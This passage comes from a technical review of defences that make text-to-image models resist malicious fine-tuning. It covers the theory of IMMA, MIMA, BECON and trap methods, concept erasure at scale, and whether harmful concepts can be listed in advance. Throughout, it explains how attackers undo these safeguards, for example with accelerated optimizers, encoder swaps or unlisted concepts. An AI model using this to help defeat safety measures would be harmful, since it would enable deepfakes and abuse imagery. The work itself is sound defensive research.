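A defender worried only about concept 1 would choose $\theta$ = diag(2, 1), which stretches the axis along which concept 1 already varies most. The Hessian for concept 1 becomes diag(16, 1), so its condition number rises from 4 to 16, the highest value the bound allows. The same stretch makes the Hessian for concept 2 diag(4, 4), so its condition number falls from 4 to 1. Someone who wants to teach the model concept 2 is therefore better off with the immunized model than with the raw data.

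The defender could compromise by stretching by the same factors along the two diagonals, at 45 degrees to the axes:

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^\top K_1\,\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 9.25 & 3.75 \\ 3.75 & 3.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This Hessian has curvatures of about 11.05 and 1.45, which gives concept 1 a condition number of about 7.6. By symmetry, concept 2 has the same value. (The paper's formula for individual curvatures is exact only when the stretching follows the data's own axes. In this case it would give 10 and 2.5, and a condition number of 4.)

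The convergence bound turns these numbers into training steps. To cut the squared distance from the best weights to 1% of its starting value, an attacker needs at most about $\ln 0.01 / \ln(1 - 1/\kappa)$ steps:

| Choice of $\theta$ | Benign task | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $\kappa$ = 1, 1 step | $\kappa$ = 4, 16 steps | $\kappa$ = 4, 16 steps |
| Stretch along the axis of concept 1 | $\kappa$ = 4, 16 steps | $\kappa$ = 16, 72 steps | $\kappa$ = 1, 1 step |
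| Stretch at 45 degrees | $\kappa$ = 4, 16 steps | $\kappa$ ≈ 7.6, 33 steps | $\kappa$ ≈ 7.6, 33 steps |

For a loss this simple, the true worst case takes about half as many steps when $\kappa$ is above 1, but the comparison between concepts stays the same.

At a benign condition number of 4, no $\theta$ protects both concepts better than the 45-degree stretch. The two covariance matrices sum to five times the identity, so rotating the stretch only shifts curvature from one concept to the other. To give both concepts a condition number of 16, the defender would have to let the benign condition number rise to about 9.5. Harmless users would then need about 41 steps instead of 16.

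### When the conflict disappears

With only two dimensions, the direction in which concept 1 varies least is the one in which concept 2 varies most. Real networks produce hundreds or thousands of features, which gives the defender more options. Suppose there is a third direction in which neither concept varies much. The benign covariance is diag(1, 1, 1), concept 1 has diag(4, 1, 1), and concept 2 has diag(1, 4, 1). The defender now has at least three ways to raise concept 1 to 16:

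| Choice of $\theta$ | Benign $\kappa$ | Concept 1 $\kappa$ | Concept 2 $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 2, 1) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| diag(2, 1, 1) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| diag(2, 1, 2) | 4 | 16 | 1 |

With diag(2, 2, 1), both concepts get the full protection without making things any harder for harmless users. But a defender who tests a single-concept defence only on the benign task and concept 1 can't tell these three models apart, although concept 2 is well protected in one, unaffected in another and easier to learn in the third.

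In this theory, a defender can therefore protect against several concepts at once if there is a direction in which they all vary little compared with the benign data. Each added concept makes such a direction harder to find, because the direction has to suit all of them. The defender also needs examples of every concept to search for one. The theory cannot show how often real concepts lack such a direction, but experiments on image models have measured failures with several concepts.

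### Slower is not impossible

Even for one concept, a high condition number slows only an attacker who uses plain gradient descent. In the toy example with curvatures of 16 and 1, dividing the feature with curvature 16 by 4 makes both curvatures equal to 1, and the attacker can then finish in one step. The features still contain all the information in the original inputs, because $\theta$ is invertible. Zheng and colleagues use this to show that immunization does not reduce the best possible performance on the benign task, but the same argument applies to the harmful task. An attacker with a squared-error loss does not need gradient descent, since a standard formula gives the best $w$ directly.

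Larger problems can use faster versions of gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues base part of their analysis on Nesterov's accelerated method, for which the number of steps grows only with the square root of the curvature, so quadrupling the curvature would only double the length of the attack. Other optimizers estimate the curvature during training and rescale the steps to suit it, much like dividing the feature by 4. Rosati and colleagues found that such optimizers easily undid earlier defences. They also proved that a skilled attacker can restore fast training after a broad class of these defences by making the model larger.

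The SpecDef method avoids the conflict between concepts because it is not selective. It greatly enlarges some of the model's weight matrices in their most important directions, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. This raises the curvature of the loss for all data, so no harmful concept should be left unprotected. However, it also slows harmless fine-tuning, so SpecDef gives up the trainability that the condition-number method is designed to preserve.

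The linear theory also assumes that the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed. DreamBooth and LoRA change those weights, so the features and their covariance change during the attack. A condition number measured at release may no longer apply after a few hundred training steps.

### Why large gradients matter

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a high condition number is not enough to protect a model, even at the start of an attack. The convergence bound is an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error, so the actual error may be much smaller. For example, curvatures of 16 and 1 give a condition number of 16. An attacker whose whole error lies in the steep direction can finish in one step, while one whose whole error lies in the flat direction needs about 36. The difference depends on where the best weights are, and therefore on the answers $y$, which do not appear in the Hessian.

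To guarantee that an attack is slow, a defender needs a bound from below, on how much of the harmful loss must remain. Nguyen and colleagues derive one that has roughly this form:

$$L_t - L^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t}\left(L_0 - L^*\right) \;-\; c \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-1-i)} \left\|\nabla L_i\right\|^2$$

- $L_t$ is the harmful loss after $t$ steps, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss the attacker can reach.
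- $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient at step $i$.
- $c$ is a positive number that grows with the attacker's learning rate.

A high condition number keeps the first term on the right large for longer. The bound subtracts a sum containing the squared size of every gradient along the way. If the gradients are large, the right-hand side soon falls below zero, and the bound no longer guarantees any protection.

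Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the released weights to be on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat. Their method, BECON, takes one short step in the direction an attacker would choose and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For a step of length $\rho$, the drop is approximately $\rho \|\nabla L\|$, so reducing it also reduces the gradient. BECON also increases the condition number of the Hessian. A language model's full Hessian is too large to compute, so BECON splits the harmful examples into small groups and uses the largest and smallest group gradients as rough proxies for the highest and lowest curvature.

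In the language-model test, raising the condition number alone cut the share of harmful answers after an attack from 24% to 20%, the plateau term alone cut it to 10%, and the two together cut it to 4%. This suggests that the gradient matters more than the condition number, at least with BECON's rough estimate of curvature.

A plateau on its own would have a weakness because, as Rosati and colleagues point out, a flat landscape allows a higher learning rate. If both curvatures in the toy example were 1, the attacker could use a learning rate of 1 and finish in one step. A small gradient in the direction the attacker needs is an obstacle only if some other direction is steep enough to keep the learning rate low. This may be why the two parts of BECON work better together.

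The plateau is also specific to the harmful examples the defender used. The loss on another concept can be steep at the same weights, because it is a different function with a different gradient. Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken when the attacker's data differ substantially from the defender's.

### Trapping the attacker

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) addresses a different weakness. Protection that depends on curvature may not last throughout fine-tuning, since the attacker can move to weights where the shape of the loss makes training easier. The paper proposes releasing the model near a trap, a local minimum of the harmful loss where any small change to the weights raises the loss, even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. Gradient descent would stop there before the model had learned the harmful task.

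The method creates the trap by limiting how far the harmful loss can fall over several simulated steps, guided by the local shape of the loss. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* reports that this method did better than curvature-only methods on a new measure, relative fine-tuning deviation, and that the model stayed accurate on its main task.

Such a trap cannot exist in the linear theory, because a squared-error loss on fixed features has only one valley and gradient descent always leads to the bottom. Deep networks can have traps, but Rosati and colleagues doubt that defenders can rely on them, citing theoretical work suggesting that bad local minima are rare and hard to find. An attacker may also be able to escape by adding random noise to each step, which can carry the weights out of the valley.

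CLAMP, by Sarker and colleagues, is a later variation on the trap. It shapes the attacker's whole fine-tuning path, so it doesn't depend only on the shape of the loss around the released weights.

Traps are harder to build for several concepts than for one, because each concept has its own loss, and fine-tuning that gets stuck on one loss may still be able to lower another from the same weights. For example, weights that trap fine-tuning on Van Gogh's paintings could still be an ordinary starting point for learning Monet's.

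## Can one model be protected against several concepts at once?

A developer who publishes an image generator publishes one set of weights, which has to resist every harmful concept at once. Zheng and Yeh ran the most direct test of whether single-concept immunization can do this in their paper on MIMA (Multi-concept Immunization against Malicious Adaptation), their successor to IMMA. They fine-tuned models to relearn the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, and measured the CLIP similarity between the models' pictures and each painter's work as the fine-tuning went on. IMMA can prepare a model for only one concept, which in this test was Van Gogh's style. The IMMA model resisted relearning that style but not Monet's or Picasso's, while the MIMA model resisted all three.

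That result comes from one trio of painters and one similarity score, but a measurement by Li and colleagues is consistent with it. Immunization changes the key and value matrices, the two cross-attention matrices that receive the prompt's text. Li and colleagues measured how strongly this change amplifies different pieces of text in models immunized against a single artist. Across five artists, it amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names in the same place in the same prompt by only 11 to 15, and random directions hardly at all. Some of the effect therefore extends to other artists, but most of it depends on the protected artist's name.

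### Running IMMA once per concept

The simplest extension is to run IMMA again for each new concept, starting from the weights the previous run produced. Zheng and Yeh have reported on this twice and reached different conclusions.

In the supplement to their IMMA paper, Zheng and Yeh immunized one model against a particular castle, then a chair, then a guitar. Textual Inversion could no longer teach the model any of them. They concluded that IMMA could potentially protect a model against several concepts, but noted that the model's ability to learn other concepts may drop more than after a single run. But in the appendix to their MIMA paper, they report that running IMMA in sequence degrades the model in general.

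Both reports can be true, because a model that can no longer draw well scores as protected against every concept. Each run of IMMA can add to the damage from earlier ones. In the single-concept tests, one run removed about 30% of the models' accuracy on other objects. If every run removed the same share, three runs would leave about a third of the original accuracy.

Textual Inversion was also the attack IMMA had resisted best when protecting single subjects, so a test with DreamBooth would have been better evidence of whether all three protections held.

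Later runs can also undo the protection from earlier ones, because the defender no longer simulates an attack on the earlier concepts. In the toy example with two conflicting concepts, stretching the data along one axis and then equally along the other would enlarge everything by the same factor, leaving both concepts as easy to learn as at the start.

### Two ways of extending IMMA

Zheng and Yeh built two baselines that use IMMA to handle all the concepts in a single run.

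**Joint** combines the pictures of all the concepts into one collection and runs IMMA on it. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the whole image network with DreamBooth. Zheng and Yeh chose DreamBooth because, among the attacks they had simulated with IMMA, it gave the best immunization.

**Compose** simulates a separate attack for each concept, changing only the key and value matrices. It then merges the results into one set of matrices and leaves all other weights frozen. This is equivalent to IMMA with Custom Diffusion as the simulated attacker.

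To compare these baselines with MIMA, Zheng and Yeh drew five random pairs and five random trios from the eight artists in their earlier tests. For each group, they started with a model from which UCE, a method that can erase several concepts at once, had removed those artists' styles. As in the IMMA tests, the defender and the attacker each had 20 generated pictures per artist. The attacker fine-tuned with LoRA for 400 steps, using four pictures per step.

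Joint gave little protection. Its MSGR by LPIPS averaged 2.9% over the ten groups, compared with 23.8% for IMMA on single artists. For one group of three, Joint scored −1.3% by CLIP and −1.2% by LPIPS, so the immunized model relearned those styles slightly better than the unprotected one. Joint scored only 0.6% on the same group by DINO.

Part of the problem may be that pooling the pictures lets the simulated attacker and the defender work on different artists in the same cycle. IMMA draws their pictures independently, one at a time in the original runs. If Joint kept that setting, with three artists the two pictures would come from different artists in two-thirds of the cycles. The attacker might take a step towards Monet while the defender measures the loss on a Picasso. Over many cycles the attacker would still learn every style, but the defender would usually measure the loss on a different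 style from the one the attacker had just trained on.

Compose did better on average, but its results varied widely between pairs. Its MSGR by LPIPS was 24.9% for the Claude Monet and Kirbi Fagan pair but only 3.0% for another pair, which scored −5.3% by DINO. Unlike Joint, Compose keeps the concepts separate, but it prepares the model for an attacker who changes only a small part of the network, and a real attacker can change the other layers too.

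### How MIMA simulates several attacks

MIMA combines separate attacks for each concept with changes to more of the network. It solves this problem:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(x^u_n, c_n;\, \text{Merge}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_n = \arg\min_{\theta'} L(x^l_n, c_n; \theta')$$

- $N$ is the number of harmful concepts, and $c_n$ is the prompt for concept $n$ in numerical form.
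- $x^l_n$ and $x^u_n$ are two separate batches of pictures of concept $n$, one for the attacker and one for the defender.
- $\theta'$ stands for the weights during an attack, which starts from $\theta$, and $\theta_n$ is the model after an attack with concept $n$.
- $L$ is the ordinary noise-prediction loss.
- Merge turns the $N$ attacked models into one.

As in IMMA, solving this exactly would take far too long, so MIMA repeats a short cycle:

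1. Draw two batches of pictures for every concept.
2. Make a copy of the current weights for each concept, and let a simulated attacker take one gradient step on that copy.
3. Merge the copies into a single model.
4. Measure how badly the merged model predicts the noise in the defender's pictures, and add up the losses for all the concepts.
5. Work out how the original weights affected that total, and take a step that raises it.
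6. Discard the copies and start again from the new weights.

The attacker's and defender's pictures always match here because the defender draws both batches for every concept. The defender also does not have to choose an attack method such as DreamBooth or LoRA, since the simulated attacker lowers the ordinary training loss.

The attacks produce $N$ different models, but the developer can release only one, so Zheng and Yeh merged them to get a single model on which to raise the loss. They also expected merging to capture the relationships between concepts, because it had worked well for teaching a model several new subjects at once.

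A defender could instead leave the copies separate and add up their losses. This would prepare the model for several attackers who each want one concept, whereas merging prepares it for one attacker who wants them all. It is not obvious which is better, because most people who copy a painter's style probably care only about that painter, but people can also combine uploaded fine-tuned models.

### What the merge does

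MIMA treats the key and value matrices differently from all the other weights. For the key and value matrices, it borrows the merging procedure from Custom Diffusion, which Kumari and colleagues had designed to help users combine models. Let $W_p$ be one of these matrices before the attacks and $W_n$ the same matrix after the attack with concept $n$. The merged matrix $\varphi$ is the solution to a constrained least-squares problem:

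$$\min_{\varphi} \; \left\| C_{\text{reg}}\,\varphi - C_{\text{reg}} W_p \right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\varphi = O$$

- $C$ contains the numerical forms of all the harmful prompts, stacked on top of each other.
- $O$ contains the output $c_n W_n$ for each harmful prompt, which is what the attacked matrix produces for its own concept.
- $C_{\text{reg}}$ contains prompts for other concepts.
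- $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix.

The constraint requires the merged matrix to give exactly the same output for each harmful prompt as the matrix from the attack on that concept alone. Among the matrices that satisfy it, the procedure picks the one that changes the output for other prompts least.

A small example shows why a plain average would not work. Suppose a prompt consists of three numbers and the matrix has a single column, (1, 1, 1), so the output is the sum of the prompt's numbers. The prompt for concept 1 is (1, 0, 0) and the prompt for concept 2 is (0, 1, 0). Each attack raises the output for its own concept from 1 to 3, which gives the columns (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). Their average is (2, 2, 1), with an output of 2 for both concepts, so averaging removes half of each attack's gain. With three concepts, it would remove two-thirds. The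 defender would then prepare for attacks much weaker than those it had simulated. The constrained merge gives (3, 3, 1) and keeps both attacks at full strength, provided that the three numbers vary equally and independently in ordinary prompts.

Adding the two changes would give the same result in this example, but real prompts overlap. If the prompts for both concepts begin with "an artwork by", adding the changes would count the effect of those shared words twice.

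The problem has an exact solution, which follows from the standard method of Lagrange multipliers:

$$\varphi^* = W_p + A^{-1}C^\top\left(CA^{-1}C^\top\right)^{-1}\left(O - CW_p\right), \qquad A = C_{\text{reg}}^\top C_{\text{reg}}$$

The last bracket is the change the attackers made to the outputs for the harmful prompts. The matrices in front of it spread that change over the weights in the way that least affects the outputs for other prompts. These matrices depend only on the prompts, so a change in $O$ always has a proportional effect on the merged matrix. This makes it easy to backpropagate the defender's gradient through the merge.

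For all the other weights, MIMA does use the plain average. Because each simulated attack is only one step long, the average has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_n\right) = \theta - \alpha\nabla\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on concept $n$ and $\alpha$ is the attacker's learning rate. The right-hand side is one training step on the pooled pictures of all the concepts, so the merged attack changes the weights outside the key and value matrices just as an attack on the pooled collection would. Each concept contributes only its share of the step, so an attacker who trained on Monet alone would move those weights further towards Monet than MIMA's merged attack does.

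### Tracing the defence back through the attack

The defender wants to change the original weights but measures the loss on the merged model, after the attacks. MIMA therefore traces the loss back through the merged model and each attacked copy to the original weights that every copy started from.

The single-weight model with the loss $(w-3)^2$ shows what the last part of this calculation adds. With a learning rate of 0.1, an attack moves the weight from $w$ to $w - 0.1 \times 2(w-3) = 0.8w + 0.6$. If the defender moves the starting weight by 1, the attacked weight moves by only 0.8, because the attack undoes a fifth of the change. The gradient through the attack includes this factor of 0.8. In a network with many weights, changes that the attacker would largely undo contribute less to the gradient, so the defender concentrates on changes that last.

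This may explain how MIMA can work with such short attacks. IMMA failed against DreamBooth when its simulated attacker restarted in every cycle, but MIMA restarts its attackers every time too, and lets them take only one step. One step still gives limited information about a long attack, as the earlier toy model with two weights showed.

Like MSGR, the objective can hide an unprotected concept, because it adds up the losses for all the concepts. An objective based on the concept with the lowest loss would match the developer's aim more closely, though it might be harder to optimize.

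### Relearning objects

MIMA did especially well with objects. In this test, UCE had erased groups of two or three of the ten kinds of object used in the IMMA experiments, and the attacker tried to bring them back with LoRA:

| Defence | Accuracy on the relearned objects |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Joint | 15.6% |
| Compose | 17.6% |
| MIMA | 1.4% |

Zheng and Yeh thus removed about 96% of the accuracy that the attacker would otherwise have regained, compared with about 95% for IMMA with one object per model. On this measure, protecting two or three objects together worked as well as protecting one.

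MIMA reduced accuracy on other objects less than IMMA did, from 81.7% before immunization to 77.1% afterwards, a loss of 4.6 points compared with 21 for the single-concept models. Sequential IMMA would lead one to expect the opposite. MIMA uses 200 pictures of general artworks or objects in the merge to help the model keep its ability to learn other things, and IMMA has no such step. The starting models also differed, since UCE had erased the objects for MIMA and ESD had erased them for IMMA, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from MIMA itself.

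Joint and Compose also helped here. Each removed more than half of the regained accuracy, although Joint had hardly any effect on styles. A classifier either recognizes a parachute or does not, so a moderate loss of quality may be enough to make it fail, while the same loss would only slightly lower the similarity to a painter's style.

### Relearning styles and learning new subjects

For styles, MIMA had the highest score in 27 of the 30 combinations of group and similarity measure. The exceptions were two pairs of artists by CLIP and one group of three by DINO, and in each of these Compose came first. All of MIMA's scores were positive. The table gives averages over the ten groups in each test:

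| Defence | Styles, CLIP | Styles, DINO | Styles, LPIPS | New subjects, CLIP | New subjects, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 2.0% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Compose | 5.2% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| MIMA | 9.1% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 5.6% | 19.5% |

Averaged over the three measures, MIMA beat Joint by about 19 percentage points on styles and Compose by about 11. Joint changes the whole network but pools the concepts, while Compose merges separate attacks but changes only the key and value matrices. Since MIMA beat both, separate attacks and a wider choice of weights both seem to matter.

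MIMA's style scores are higher than IMMA's averages for single artists on all three measures, which shows that the failure of Joint was not inevitable. This does not prove that MIMA protects each artist better, because the two experiments differ in how the styles were erased and how long the attacker trained.

MIMA scored better with three artists than with two, although its scores should have fallen if each added concept made immunization harder. Its average by DINO was 40.6% for groups of three and 27.5% for pairs, and by LPIPS it was 36.8% and 23.3%. Compose improved in the same way, so the reason probably lies in the test. In the examples that Zheng and Yeh illustrate, the attacker relearns all the artists in one model. In 400 steps of four pictures each, an attacker can go through 40 pictures 40 times but 60 pictures only about 27 times, so each artist gets less training when there are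 three. The groups also contain different artists, and some styles are harder to relearn than others.

The results are weaker for personalization, with subjects such as a castle, a car and a pair of glasses. MIMA came first in 19 of 20 comparisons, but its average CLIP lead over Joint was less than two points, compared with seven for styles. Its DINO average was also well below the one for styles.

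On these subjects, the scores fell slightly with a third concept, from 6.3% to 5.0% by CLIP and from 20.7% to 18.3% by DINO. Joint also did better than Compose, although Compose had done better on styles. An erased style has a name that the model once connected with a particular look, and the key and value matrices carry that connection. A new subject comes with a made-up word and details that the model has never seen, so protection that concentrates on those matrices may miss more of what the attacker changes.

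This difference matters for deepfakes of private people, one of the harms discussed earlier, because they depend on personalization and a somewhat worse likeness may still be recognizable. Zheng and Yeh say the MIMA models in the style test show only "a degree of resistance" to LoRA, and the smaller gaps for new subjects warrant at least as much caution.

### Does each added artist weaken the protection?

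Scores from a second laboratory make it possible to compare one model for several artists with a separate model for each. Li and colleagues ran MIMA on four groups of artists and IMMA on five single artists. They used the same attack settings for both and averaged SGR over CLIP, DINO and LPIPS. For three of the groups, they had tested every member individually:

| Artists | MIMA, one model for the group | IMMA, average of separate models |
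|---|---|---|
| Kilian Eng, Kelly McKernan | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Kilian Eng, Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| Kelly McKernan, Van Gogh | 16.6% | 20.6% |

Protecting the artists together seems to have weakened the protection only slightly. Adding Kinkade to the first pair left the group's average almost unchanged, and MIMA scored higher than separate IMMA models for two of the three groups. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are not evidence that either method is better. The fourth group (Eng, Monet and Tyler Edlin) scored 15.6%. MIMA averaged 20.8% over all four groups, a little below the 24.4% in Zheng and Yeh's own style tests.

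The comparison is not entirely fair, because MIMA started from models erased with UCE and IMMA from models erased with ESD. The MIMA attacker also trained on the whole group's pictures together, while an attacker who wanted only McKernan's style could use every training step on her work. The comparison is still good evidence that MIMA's results do not depend on one laboratory's choice of artists.

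Under these settings, MIMA largely fixes the problem found in the test with Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. However, Li and colleagues also found that its protection shrinks or disappears when the attacker's fine-tuning differs from what the defender prepared for. Single-concept methods have the same weakness, and simulating more concepts does not remove it.

### Work since MIMA

In their November 2026 overview of the field, Li and colleagues cite MIMA as the work that immunizes a model against several concepts at once. They also cite a related method that makes it harder for image classifiers to learn a set of restricted classes from a few examples. Most later work on image generators has improved other parts of the defence.

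GIFT, by Abdalla and colleagues, makes immunization less damaging, and CLAMP, by Sarker and colleagues, makes it last through longer attacks. A developer could give either method a mixed collection of harmful pictures, but Joint's results show that pooling concepts is risky. CLAMP's limit on the attacker's progress would also have to hold for each concept separately, because the attacker's steps could shrink quickly on one painter's work and slowly on another's. A natural test would be to combine MIMA's separate attacks with GIFT's training on harmless pictures.

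Research on concept erasure offers another approach. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a method that looks for the parts of an image generator responsible for a concept and edits only those. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks of the network, so the researchers could erase each separately and combine the edited blocks without further training. Both erasures stayed about as effective as before the blocks were combined.

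In *Concept Acupuncturist*, churches and parachutes sat in the same block, so the researchers erased them one after the other, and both stayed suppressed. FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from reference pictures (lower is better), rose to 66.6 for five other kinds of object. The paper describes this as a controlled effect on quality.

Erasure of this kind does not ensure that a model resists later fine-tuning, but the distinction between separate and shared blocks could also be useful for immunization. If two defences changed different parts of a model, a developer might be able to prepare them separately and combine them, which would make it easier to add protection against another concept later. IMMA and GIFT would not allow this in their present form, because both change the cross-attention layers for every concept. Even defences in separate blocks could interfere with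 each other once an attacker fine-tuned the whole network.

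## Can the harmful concepts be listed in advance?

MIMA can protect a model against several concepts, but the defender has to choose them in advance. Henderson and colleagues explicitly assume that the harmful use is "known and defined" and that the defender has data resembling it. IMMA and MIMA also require both, but an attacker can decide what to train on years after the model is released.

### The weakest-item argument

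This leads to an objection to immunization in general, which rests on three premises:

1. The defender prepares for a finite list of targets.
2. The attacker picks the target, and can pick one that the defender left off the list or protected badly.
3. A single success is enough to do the harm.

If all three hold, the model is only as safe as its worst-protected harmful concept, and every concept missing from the list counts as unprotected. A high average score therefore doesn't protect against someone who wants the concept that was erased least well. For example, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an erasure method, CeFlune, that removed five concepts from one model with an average score of 83.9%. Three of them, including parachutes, scored at least 89.5%, but churches scored 67% and nudity only 65%.

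The list of harmful concepts is finite, but some of a defence's effect may extend to concepts not on it, as Li and colleagues found with other artists' names. A defender can also slow down all fine-tuning, as SpecDef does. This requires no list, but it slows down harmless users too.

The premise about the attacker's choice fits an attacker who will settle for any harm, but most people who misuse an image generator probably want something specific. A gap in the list helps only those who want the missing concept. Someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate, for example, has no use for a model that can imitate an unlisted painter.

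The third premise is strong within one kind of harm, because a successful attacker can upload the fine-tuned model for everyone else who wants to do the same harm. The premise doesn't carry over to other kinds of harm.

So immunization does not make a model safe, but it can still reduce harm. Suppose one kind of misuse causes 60% of the harm done with a model, and immunization stops 90% of it. Total harm falls by 54%, even if every other misuse stays as easy as before. If half of the people it stops switch to something equally harmful, total harm falls by 27%. The value of a short list therefore depends on how concentrated the harm is and how readily attackers switch to another target or another model.

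Henderson and colleagues defend their method by comparing it to red teaming, in which a developer plays the attacker to find problems before release. They want more confidence that "certain known harmful tasks are blocked", but they also warn that developers may become overconfident in the mechanism.

Harm from image generators does seem fairly concentrated. Sexual images of real people and of children are the most serious misuse described so far, and nudity covers part of both. But the case for a short list is much weaker because nudity, its most important item, is often among the hardest concepts to remove. CeFlune protected against nudity least well of its five concepts, and IMMA only halved the amount that came back after fine-tuning. GIFT did better, but on a model immunized against nothing else.

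### How long would the list be?

Developers already write lists of forbidden uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and Reka's had 15. Disinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies, child harm in 21, and weapons in only 7.

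Many of these restrictions, such as the one on medical advice, matter little for an image generator. Others are too broad to count as one concept. A ban on impersonation, for example, covers every living person, and no developer could have listed all their names in advance. Hawkins and colleagues found little-known Instagram users among the subjects of existing model variants.

MIMA's largest published test covers three concepts. For personalization, Zheng and Yeh drew them from only thirteen subjects, such as a particular sofa or plant. These subjects, like the French horns in their test on objects, stand in for the things people need protection from.

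Concept erasure has been applied to many more concepts. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from one copy of Stable Diffusion. A face recognition program then identified the erased celebrities in 4% of the pictures generated of them, down from 96%. It still recognized 100 other celebrities 85% of the time, down from 94%. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports removing 1,000 artists' styles with a method called EMCID, with hardly any loss of general image quality.

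Those numbers don't show that immunization could reach the same scale, because a model with erased concepts does not have to withstand fine-tuning. EMCID changes only the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, so an attacker could undo the edit without any training by swapping in the original encoder, which is freely available. Still, erasure is the best available evidence on how a long list of concepts affects an image generator.

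### What a longer list costs

Computing time is the smallest problem. With three concepts, each of MIMA's training steps takes about 2.6 seconds on one data-centre processor, so the 300 steps used for styles and objects take 13 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the list, 100 concepts would take about seven hours, which is very little computing time compared with training the model. More concepts might also need more steps, but a developer could run those too.

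MIMA's merging procedure would reach its limit sooner. It requires the merged matrix to reproduce the attacked output exactly for every token, or word fragment, in every harmful prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each token as 768 numbers, so by a simple count of equations, the matrix can meet at most 768 independent requirements. At eight tokens per concept, the limit is 96 concepts. (This limit follows from the formula and is not in the MIMA paper.) A longer list would need an approximate merge. Lu and colleagues use one to combine 100 separate LoRA corrections, and their results depend heavily on how they merge them. In a version that used a plain weighted average and also lacked another part of their method, recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep fell to 32%.

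MIMA would also need a different starting point. Its tests on styles and objects began with models that UCE had already edited. After UCE erased 100 styles, Lu and colleagues measured an FID of 77.7 on ordinary prompts, compared with 14.0 for the original model (lower is better).

Damage to harmless concepts is the more basic difficulty. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erased lists of different lengths and checked how often a classifier recognized 100 objects that they had meant to keep:

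| What the researchers erased | Kept objects recognized, MACE | Kept objects recognized, Tu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities and 4 words for sexual content | 50.6% | 65.0% |

Adding celebrities to the list made the model worse at drawing objects, although the two are largely unrelated. Both methods show the same trend, so a better method slows the damage but does not stop it. *ActErase* (2026) reports a similar decline in general image quality as its list grew from one object to ten.

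Erasing the concepts one after another is worse still. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase 14 concepts in sequence, and the FID rose from 18 to between 171 and 199, depending on the order. A nudity detector found at most one exposed body part in the resulting pictures, compared with 621 for the original model, but by then the model could no longer draw much of anything. Erasing all 14 together gave an FID of 22.6, but the detector still found 204 body parts. A developer who added a new harm to the list every few months would have to erase in sequence or start again from the original model each time.

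Some recent results are more encouraging. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) describes erasing ten objects at once from Z-Image, a newer image generator, with little loss on harmless prompts. The objects were everyday things such as bananas, umbrellas and snowmen, and each had a harmless replacement for the model to draw instead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a method worked about as well on seven kinds of harmful content at once as on each kind separately (73.1% and 73.6%). But that method steers each picture while the model is drawing it and doesn't change the weights, so someone who had downloaded the model could switch it off.

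Much depends on how closely the targets are related. *HOSE* (2026), which describes another erasure method, suggests that unrelated concepts should hardly interfere with each other, while related ones may share directions in the model's representation of text. Real lists contain many related items. Tu and colleagues found that as they erased more celebrities, models treated with several of the methods lost the ability to draw a person at all. A shared name can cause trouble too. To keep the erasure of Bill Clinton from spoiling pictures of Bill Murray, Lu and colleagues had to concentrate the training on the later stages of drawing, when a vague face turns into a particular one.

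### Where does a concept end?

Even nudity is hard to define precisely enough to measure. Lu and colleagues used NudeNet, a standard detector, which counted 743 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion. Slightly more than half were armpits, bellies or feet, so a poster for swimming lessons or a dermatology textbook could also set off the detector.

A hospital might reasonably want to fine-tune an image generator on pictures of skin conditions or breast examinations. When developers erase concepts, they can try to separate these pictures from pornography by wording. Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", none of which a doctor would need in a caption. Immunization can't rely on wording in the same way because the attacker writes the captions. It has to make some pictures of bare skin hard to learn and leave others easy, and the condition-number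 theory suggests this is difficult when the two sets of pictures vary in similar ways.

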